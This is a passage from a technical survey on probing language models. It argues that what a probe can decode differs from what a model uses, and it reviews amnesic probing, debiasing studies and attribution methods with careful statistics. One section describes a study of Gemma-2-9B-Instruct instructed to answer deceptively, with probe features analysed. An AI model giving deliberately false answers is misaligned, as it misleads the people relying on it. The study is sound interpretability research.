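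Properties also follow a roughly similar order across models and studies. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 properties by depth in each model, using a centre of gravity with the minimum subtracted. For vectors averaged over sentences, the rankings correlated above 0.3 for every pair of models and reached more than 0.7 within the encoders and within the decoders. Word frequency came early, while emotional and sensory properties came later. Coreference also peaks late in Tenney and colleagues' study, and in BERT and ELECTRA when measured by compression. The order of properties that lie close together, such as dependencies and semantic roles, depends on the measure.

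Which layer is best is the least reliable result. XLNet's best layer for coreference is layer 9, but layers 6 to 8 score within about 1% of it, and another random seed could easily change which layer comes first. It would be more accurate to report the range of layers whose scores differ from the best by no more than the variation between seeds. This would also show when a profile is too flat to have a meaningful peak.

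## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A property is encoded at a layer if a probe can predict it from the layer's vectors, and used if the model's output depends on it. A layer profile shows only where a property is encoded. The probe isn't part of the model, and the later layers that compute the output from those vectors may not use a property that the probe predicts easily. Measuring the encoding in bits doesn't show whether the model uses it either.

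Two models can have identical probing scores at a layer even if only one of them uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the layer outputs two numbers, u and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a token is a noun whenever v is +1. Each model then answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = au + bv. The first model has a = 5 and b = 0, and the second has a = 0 and b = 5. If we change v from +1 to −1, the first model's answers stay the same, while the second model's probability of "yes" drops from 99.3% to 0.7%. But a probe for nouns has the same accuracy and codelength on both models, and both layers have one bit of mutual information and of linear V-information with the labels. Any other probing score computed from this layer would also be the same for both, because the vectors and labels don't depend on a or b.

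A model can also use information that a probe misses. If later layers multiply u by v, the output may depend on a product that a linear probe on (u, v) can't find. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change something, such as the training task or the vectors, and observe the result.

### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and probed them for the tense of the main verb and for whether its subject and its object were singular or plural. For each property, they trained one encoder on a control dataset in which every sentence had the same value, and another on an equally large random sample of MNLI for comparison. In the tense control, for example, all 69,652 training pairs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help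 a model choose an answer.

The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for one encoder, a bidirectional LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%. The first number in each cell is for the encoder trained on ordinary data, and the second is for the encoder trained with the property held constant.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors | Random initial word vectors |
|---|---|---|
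| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, holding the property constant lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across all four encoders and three properties. The probe was trained and tested on different target words, so it couldn't rely on memorising which verbs were in the past tense.

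Much of the encoded information came from the word vectors the encoders started with, and training on the control data evidently didn't remove it. That makes the first column less surprising, but the second column still shows that the encoders held some information that was of no use in their training task. The controls aren't perfect, because a parser labeled tense and number, and its labels matched those of an established probing dataset only 88–89% of the time. The control data therefore probably included some sentences in the other tense.

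An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated pairs of strings from the letters a and b, where the answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random position in half the strings. A probe detected which strings contained a c well above chance, even though the c had no effect on the answer. Smaller encoders kept less of this information, which suggests that a network discards irrelevant detail mainly when it lacks the capacity to keep it.

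None of these encoders was a Transformer, and the probes were scored by accuracy. Codelength would have measured how easily a probe learns tense from each encoder, but a short codelength on the control encoder, like high accuracy, would not have shown whether the encoder uses tense.

### Removing a property from BERT

Amnesic probing changes the vectors instead of the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection:

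1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the null space of W, the set of vectors for which W gives zero. The classifier can now learn nothing from its input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until the best classifier is within one point of always guessing the most common label.

Each round removes at most as many directions as the property has labels. Removing any directions could damage the model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. If the control did as much damage, they would conclude that there was no evidence that the model uses the property.

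The results below are for the final layer of BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (That is high because the word was visible in the input.)

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label, % | Probe accuracy, % | Words correct after random removal, % | Words correct after removing the property, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
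| Dependency labels | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Coarse parts of speech are the clearest case of information the model uses. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information the model doesn't use. A probe identifies them far better than chance, yet word prediction improved very slightly when they were removed.

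The result for dependency labels is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. The procedure left only 30 of 768 directions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the word masked, as in BERT's training. The procedure then removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the vector has, and both kinds of removal took BERT from 57% to 4.67%. By their own rule, the masked result is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, although they conclude from the unmasked experiment that it does.

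Projection can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each projected vector and retrained the output layer. With coarse parts of speech, this raised accuracy from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to explain the lost accuracy. With dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8%. The check is somewhat lenient, because the correct label may add information that was never in BERT's vectors. When the word was masked, adding correct coarse parts of speech gave 66.5%, well above BERT's original 57%.

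### Six properties are too few for a correlation

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance for word prediction (Spearman |ρ| ≈ 0.09, p = 0.871). Later papers often repeat this finding, but it is based on the six rows of the table and on a measure that doesn't account for how easy each property is to guess.

Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, at 93.5%, but always guessing "no entity" would score 86.1%. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss in word prediction rises to 0.77. If we also subtract the damage from random removal, it is about 0.5. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these correlations is significant. The result for phrase boundaries is enough to refute the claim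 that high probe accuracy implies use, but testing whether the two tend to go together would take many more properties.

### Where BERT uses parts of speech

Removing coarse part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions of masked function words much more than its predictions of masked nouns. Accuracy fell from 43% to 34% on nouns, but from 82% to 17% on determiners ("the", "a") and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. This difference makes sense, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Without the part-of-speech information, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or a verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

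Elazar and colleagues then removed coarse parts of speech from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. For masked words, the removal reduced the model's accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, though a probe could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. For visible words, accuracy fell most at layer 11, by 41 points, though a probe scored above 80% at every layer. The layer profiles in the previous section therefore don't show how much the model uses the information at each layer.

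Effects at early layers are harder to interpret because the projection removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can partly rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost 6 to 13 points of accuracy. After removal from the upper half, they lost 17 to 46 points. A small effect at an early layer may therefore mean that BERT doesn't use the property there, or that later layers have rebuilt it.

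Other models show similar mismatches between layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tests Transformers trained to count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' vectors changed the answer, though probes found little there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from these vectors, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe on the full vector could tell tasks apart almost perfectly at every layer, probably from surface words such as "True" and "and", but the causal effect was concentrated around an early layer.

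### Removing parts of a probe's direction

Amnesic probing removes everything that a series of probes can find. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a single probe's direction matter. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and took a linear probe at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones.

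To take the probe apart, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a vector h as a sum of a few features from a long list (16,384 here). Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the input. If the probe's weights are w, its score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to each feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the vector and counted how often the answer changed.

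| Features removed | Answers changed, % | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| 16 that rank high on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| 16 most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| 16 with the highest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| 16 at random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the features from both lists did, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights don't identify the features that drive the model's behavior.

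That is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Alignment doesn't account for the strength fᵢ, so a feature can rank first even if it is almost always zero and contributes nothing to the probe's score. The first row of the table corrects for this because Tiwari and colleagues chose its features by how much they contributed to the score on real inputs, without using the model's gradients. Removing those features changed more answers than removing any other set. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers. As Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge, the information the probe reads does therefore affect this model's answers.

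A direction can also affect the answer without the model using it as a record of truth. In one test, removing the features from both lists turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True". All of this evidence comes from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and mainly one probe.

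### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

If models relied on the syntax that probes find, one might expect models with better probing scores to make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They measured grammatical judgement by accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

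They trained three kinds of syntax probe. The best known, the structural probe, looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the parse tree

One can rebuild a tree from these distances and count its correct links. Agarwal and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, then fitted a line to predict BLiMP accuracy from this score.

None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. For the structural probe, the p-value was 0.117 and the adjusted R² was 0.049. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (as in "the girl saw herself") had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. That result deserves caution because a control probe, trained to predict how similar two words are in meaning, significantly predicted models' accuracy on irregular word forms, though the two should be largely unrelated.

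Agarwal and colleagues write that probing "does not at all predict" performance on these judgements, but 32 models are too few to support a claim that strong. The structural probe's result amounts to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Their results within each model are harder to dismiss. For four difficult sets of sentences, they compared whether the model judged each pair correctly with whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, most models had both succeed or both fail only 40–60% of the time. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose parse trees for whole sentences were significantly better for the pairs they judged correctly.

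These comparisons involve no intervention, so they can't show that a model ignores syntax. The model may use syntactic information in a form that these probes don't capture, or at a layer other than the one with the best score. The comparisons also measure the share of correct links, so they can't show how codelength would have performed.

### What a model will learn

The evidence so far concerns what a trained model does now. Extractability has been better at predicting what a model will learn from further training.

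Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, studied training data with two features that could explain the labels. The target feature determines the label, and the spurious feature usually occurs with the target feature. Before fine-tuning, they measured the codelength of each feature from the pretrained model's vectors. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different numbers of examples in which one feature occurred without the other, and tested which feature the model relied on.

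The model needed few such examples to learn the right rule when the target feature was easy to extract compared with the spurious one, and many more when it was relatively hard to extract. The correlations were significant on both artificial and more natural sentences. Here, the training data and the relative codelengths of the two features together predict whether the model uses the target feature. A short codelength for the target feature isn't enough if the spurious feature's is even shorter.

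*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of RoBERTa, makes the same distinction without codelengths. It first tests whether a model can learn a linguistic feature. It then fine-tunes the successful models on ambiguous data, which fits a linguistic rule and a superficial one equally well, to see which rule they prefer. The models preferred linguistic rules only after pretraining on abundant data. Evidently, models become able to learn a feature well before they prefer it.

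Immer and colleagues argue that probing should aim to measure a representation's inductive bias for a task, meaning how far it favours some solutions over others before training begins.

### Gender information and biased predictions

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested both readings on the same models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from their biographies, using the original training data or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing removed names and words such as "she" and "husband". Subsampling dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and oversampling repeated biographies to reach the same balance. They then used the online code to measure how much the vector that the classifier uses helps compress the gender labels.

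To measure bias in the predictions, they calculated for each occupation how much more often the model recognised women than men, and correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model follows the stereotype. Finally, they froze RoBERTa and retrained only the classification layer on the original, biased data.

| Training data | Gender compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
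|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the bias but barely changed the compression. The gender information was still in the vectors, and a new classification layer soon restored most of the bias. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. They also trained a classification layer on subsampled data without changing RoBERTa, and this reduced the bias too. Because the vectors stayed the same, the gender compression must have stayed the same. This is a real example of the two invented models with different values of a and b.

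Across the models, compression explained 5% of the variation in this measure of bias before retraining and 30% afterwards. The share it explained rose for eight of the nine measures. This fits the idea that extractability describes what a new layer could learn more than what the current layer does.

But the prediction is rough, since after retraining the scrubbed model is about as biased as the subsampled one, with half the compression. The models also come from only four kinds of training data, each repeated with ten random seeds, so the data points are not fully independent evidence. An untrained RoBERTa had a gender compression of 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model trained on the original data, so a high value doesn't necessarily reflect anything the model has learned about gender.

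### Less biased predictions, more extractable bias

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found what looks like the opposite relationship. They studied a shortcut that models learn from MNLI, where the second sentence in a pair usually follows from the first if the first contains all of its words. The HANS test set contains pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

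Several training methods discourage the shortcut by using a second, weaker model that tends to learn only the bias. Debiased focal loss, for example, multiplies the usual loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.81 if p is 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

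Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT in this way and computed online codes for whether a pair had overlapping words. They used equal numbers of pairs with and without overlap, so skewed labels don't inflate the compression. These are four of their models:

| Model | Compression of overlap | Correct where the shortcut fails, % |
|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
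| Product of experts, another debiasing method | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 |

Overlap was easier for a probe to extract from the models that relied on it less. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which discourages the shortcut more strongly, also increased the compression.

Across three datasets and three kinds of bias, six of the seven correlations between robustness and compression were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and by our calculation none is individually significant at the 5% level. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two of the debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one but still did better on HANS. It is therefore safer to conclude that debiasing often makes a bias easier to extract than that it always does. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) later found that its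 own method lowered compression, while every other method it compared raised it.

A possible explanation is that a model has to detect the overlap to discount it. During training, it still sees both ordinary pairs, where overlap is a good clue, and exceptions, where it isn't. Telling them apart may be easier if the vector encodes the overlap clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov note that more extractable bias isn't necessarily bad.

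Much of the conflict with Orgad and colleagues disappears once we separate what a model uses now from what a new layer would learn to use. Debiasing can train the final layer to discount overlap even though overlap remains easy to extract from the vectors, just as subsampling trained the final layer to discount gender. In both cases, compression is a poor guide to the model's current predictions, but it might still predict well what a new layer would learn from biased data.

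Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned models for coreference, and there extractability did track the models' current behaviour. Gender compression explained 82% of the variation in one measure of bias before they retrained the final layers, and 71% afterwards. The relationship may depend on the kind of debiasing. The most effective method in the coreference experiments added copies of sentences with the genders swapped, which reduced both bias and compression, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov's methods left the sentences unchanged and altered only their weight in training.

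A useful next experiment would be to freeze the encoders of Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models and retrain only the classification layer on ordinary MNLI. If models learn to use the features that are easiest to extract, the models with the highest compression for overlap should return to the overlap shortcut most readily, even though they now rely on it least.

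## What would a correlation with attribution scores show?

The experiments in the previous section changed a model's training data or its vectors, which takes a new run for every property and layer. Attribution scores take less computation. They divide a model's output among the parts that produced it, such as input words or hidden units, and most of them need only gradients, which standard software computes. A researcher could calculate an attribution score for each layer and compare the scores with a layer profile of compression. A high correlation would not be enough to show that the model uses the information a probe finds, because two layer profiles can correlate for several reasons unrelated to use.

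### Four ways to measure a contribution

Suppose a language model is given "The pictures of Martha" and scores "do" and "does" as the next word. Let F be the score for "do" minus the score for "does", so F is positive when the plural verb scores higher.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method compares the input x, made up of the coordinates of the word vectors, with a baseline x′ that stands for missing input, often a vector of zeros. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and averages the gradient on the way:

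IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all coordinates add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A word's score is the sum over its coordinates.

Gradient times activation is simpler. It multiplies the value of a hidden unit y by the gradient at the actual input:

y · ∂F/∂y

Gradient times activation takes one gradient calculation, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients, but its scores can be badly wrong. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is also zero. Integrated gradients averages a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, then multiplies that average by the change in input, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Gradient times activation can also be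 too high. If F = max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, the output is only 0.1 but the score is 1.1.

Layer conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), who proposed it in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used the chain rule to find how much of the attribution flows through a unit y:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

As the input moves from x′ to x, the unit's value changes as well, and one can write the same quantity more simply as

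Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

Conductance adds up how much each small change in y changes the output. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) both point out that it is therefore integrated gradients along the hidden layer's path, which is usually curved.

Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), uses no gradients. In an attention layer, every token j supplies a value vector, and the layer adds a weighted sum of these to the vector of token i. Value Zeroing sets the value vectors of token j to zero, leaves the attention weights as they were, and recomputes the layer's output for token i. The score is the cosine distance between the new vector and the original:

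C(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ without j, hᵢ)

It measures how much one layer uses token j to build token i's vector, and doesn't involve the model's final output.

These methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. For F = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley–Shubik method gives each input half. Shapley–Shubik averages over the possible orders of switching the inputs on. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

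### The model's output and the probe's output

A researcher can apply most of these attribution methods to either the model's output or a probe's. Only attribution to the model's output gives evidence about whether the model uses a property.

The two invented models from the previous section show why. Both have a layer that outputs u and v, where v marks nouns, but the first model's score is 5u and the second's is 5v. For a token with u = v = 1, a baseline of zeros and a probe that scores nouns by 5v, attribution to the probe's output gives 0 to u and 5 to v in both models. Attribution to the model's score gives 5 to u and 0 to v in the first model, and the reverse in the second.

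Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, calculated attribution to a probe. At each layer of BERT, they averaged the vectors of a sentence's tokens, trained a probe on 100,000 such averages, and scored token i by

(∂p/∂h_avg) · hᵢ

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is gradient times activation, up to a constant factor, and it shows which tokens carry the information that the probe reads.

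For the tense of the main verb, the word pieces "-ed" and "-s" had high scores at every layer. For the number of the object, the highest-scoring tokens included "a", "an" and "-s". BERT's tokeniser doesn't distinguish the plural "-s" of "books" from the verbal "-s" of "reads", but in the higher layers the vectors for the two uses formed separate clusters. The share of exactly correct estimates of sentence length fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last, and the length information that remained in the higher layers was mainly in full stops and the marker at the end of the input.

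One of their tasks comes close to comparing attribution with a layer profile. The probe had to detect sentences with swapped clauses, such as "I cut myself and the glass broke". Across layers, the attribution to "and" or "but" rose and fell with the probe's accuracy, as did the distance between the conjunction's vectors in the original and swapped sentences. The attribution and the accuracy come from the same probe, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Measuring the distance doesn't require a probe, and the result supports the same conclusion about where BERT encodes the swap. These results don't show whether BERT's predictions depend on that encoding.

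Mohebbi and colleagues measured accuracy rather than codelength, but they based a control on an idea from MDL probing. They retrained each probe on a tenth of the data and compared the new attributions with the original ones. Averaged over layers, the correlations ranged from 0.60 for object number to 0.84 for tense and swapped words. This suggests that attribution scores don't depend much on the amount of training data.

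### Every complete layer has the same total

A researcher could give each layer a single score for attribution to the model's output by adding up the conductance of every unit in the layer. This score is the same at every depth if each layer is complete, meaning that the rest of the model receives all its information about the input through that layer.

By the chain rule, adding (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) over all units of a complete layer gives dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes along the path. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), which doesn't depend on the layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues present this as an advantage of conductance, since every layer then accounts for the whole prediction. But it leaves the correlation between compression and the layer totals undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of both variables and the totals have a standard deviation of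 zero. In practice, software approximates the integral, so the totals will differ slightly, and an analysis that overlooked this would correlate compression with numerical error.

In a Transformer, a complete layer consists of the vectors of all tokens at one depth. Parts of it can still vary, as in this invented six-layer model. We use "The picture of Martha" as the baseline for "The pictures of Martha", so the two inputs differ only in number. With a baseline of zeros, the attribution to "pictures" would cover everything about the word, not just its number. Suppose F is 4 for the plural sentence and −4 for the singular one, and none of the difference passes through "of". The last column gives the compression of the subject's number from the vector of "Martha", where the model predicts the verb.

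| Layer | Conductance at "pictures" | Conductance at "Martha" | Total | Compression at "Martha" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The architecture determines the first and last rows. At layer 0, only the vector of "pictures" differs between the two sentences, and after layer 6, the model computes its prediction from the vector of "Martha" alone. Between these layers, attention moves the information from the position of "pictures" to that of "Martha".

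The conductance of individual components, such as MLPs, may also differ from layer to layer. An MLP's output is only part of the layer's output, because the incoming vector also bypasses the MLP. The conductances of the MLPs needn't add up to the total, because the same flow can pass through several MLPs in turn.

Summing absolute values is a third option, but the total depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose a layer has two units with the values 5x and 2x, and F is the first minus the second. For x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the conductances are 5 and −2, which add up to 3, or to 7 if we ignore the signs. We could also describe the same layer by the sum and the difference of its units, 7x and 3x. F then depends only on the difference, so the conductances are 0 and 3. The absolute total drops from 7 to 3, even though a linear probe could do equally well with either description.

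The most relevant quantity is the conductance through the subspace that carries the property. If P projects a vector onto the directions that a linear probe for number reads, this is

Cond_P = ∫₀¹ ∇F · P(dh/dα) dα

where h is the layer's vector and ∇F is the gradient with respect to it. The remaining directions account for the rest of the total. With the singular sentence as the baseline, the share through P is the part of number's effect on the verb that passes through the directions the probe found. A weak probe may find poor directions, which would lower both this share and the compression and so create a correlation by itself. It would be safer to find P with separate data and a separate probe, and to compare its share with that of random subspaces of the same size.

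### Three designs

Once the attribution score can vary, a researcher still has to choose the data points. They could be layers of one model, sentences or token positions at one layer, properties, training checkpoints, or models. The table gives the conclusion each result would support and the main alternative to it.

| Data points | High correlation | No correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
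| Layers of one model | The output depends more on layers where the property is easier to extract, or both measures change with depth | The easiest layers to probe aren't the ones that matter most, or there are too few layers to tell | The output depends more on layers where the property is hard to extract, or the two measures concern different tokens |
| Sentences or token positions at one layer | The subject probably supplies the number information at the verb, or both measures reflect how simple the sentence is | The information comes from other words, or is equally easy to extract everywhere | The model may take the number from the subject at a later layer when the verb's position lacks it |
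| Properties, checkpoints or models | Properties that are easier to extract have more effect on the output | Ease of extraction is a poor guide to use | Models may encode clearly what they have learned to discount |

None of these results would prove that the model uses the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats probing, attribution and causal intervention as separate approaches and argues that revealing a network's causal structure requires causal intervention.

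### When both measures rise with depth

In the invented model, conductance at "Martha" is 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 in layers 1 to 6, and compression is 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17. The correlation is 0.99, which looks like very strong evidence that the model relies on number information in the layers where it is easiest to extract.

Both measures rise almost in a straight line, so each also correlates above 0.99 with the layer number. To control for depth, we fit a line to each measure and correlate what is left over:

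| Layer | Compression minus its line | Conductance minus its line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The correlation is now exactly −1 because conductance rises less between layers where compression rises more. From layer to layer, compression rises by 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, while conductance rises by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1.

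The partial correlation of −1 is no more reliable than the raw correlation of 0.99. If the compressions had been 4.3, 6.4, 9.5, 11.5, 14.6 and 16.7, the raw correlation would still be above 0.99, but the one that controls for depth would be close to +1. These values differ from the original ones by at most about 0.6, and retraining the probe with another random seed might change them by that much. From these six layers, we can conclude only that both measures rise with depth.

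More layers help less than one might hope. If the layers were independent, a correlation would have to reach 0.81 with six layers, 0.58 with twelve and 0.35 with thirty-two to be significant at the 5% level. They aren't independent, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and neighbouring layers therefore tend to have similar scores. According to a standard approximation, n layers are worth only

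n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

independent ones, where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbouring layers for the two measures. If both are 0.8, twelve layers are worth 2.6. Training the same architecture several times from different starting weights would give better data, since each trained model provides a new pair of profiles.

Another useful check is to correlate the attribution profile for grammatical number with the compression of other properties, such as tense. If the profile matches compression for tense as well as for number, the correlation reflects something that all the profiles share.

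*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) has several of these problems. It compares a conductance profile with another layer profile, though it doesn't use probes for linguistic properties. The researchers counted how many words each layer's MLP had the highest conductance for when the model predicted the next word. They also used each layer's conductance to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and counted how many points in the brain each layer predicted best. The two sets of counts correlated at 0.87 in GPT-2, 0.84 in Phi-2 and 0.91 in Llama 2.

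Both counts were high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, so a few layers at the ends strongly influence the correlation. The correlation held when Rahimi and colleagues dropped the last layer, but it held without both ends only in some models. Some agreement is also likely because both counts come from the same conductance scores. At the last layer, almost all the conductance was on the most recent word, which they interpret as a bias towards position. But this result follows from the architecture, because the model computes its prediction from that position, as in the last row of our table.

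### Number agreement in BERT

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* correlates layer-wise codelength with attribution for the same property. The experiment used 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, in which BERT had to fill in a masked word that agrees in number with a cue word. In "The pictures of Martha [masked] not disgust Anne", the cue is "pictures". BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, and in 99% after fine-tuning on half the sentences.

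On the other half, the study measured two things at each of BERT's twelve layers. The first was the online code's compression of the label "singular" or "plural" from the vector of the masked word. The second was cue alignment, the share of a method's total score that falls on the cue. These are the Spearman correlations between the two:

| Method | BERT before fine-tuning | BERT after fine-tuning |
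|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention weights × length of value vectors | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights alone | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

The paper concludes that Value Zeroing identifies the layers where BERT uses the cue, and that gradient-based methods are unreliable for comparing layers. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the gradient-based scores measure how much the prediction depends on each token's vector at a given layer, while compression is measured on the masked word's vector. As information about number moves from the cue to the masked word, attribution to the cue should fall and compression at the masked word should rise. The invented model shows the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.99 between compression at "Martha" and conductance at "pictures". Even gradient methods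 that worked perfectly could therefore produce strong negative correlations here. A fairer test would compare compression and attribution at the same position.

The positive correlation for Value Zeroing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper reports that compression rose steadily with depth. If it rose at every layer, the layers would rank the same by compression as by depth. Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks, so the correlation of 0.65 would equal the correlation between cue alignment and layer number, and controlling for depth would be impossible.

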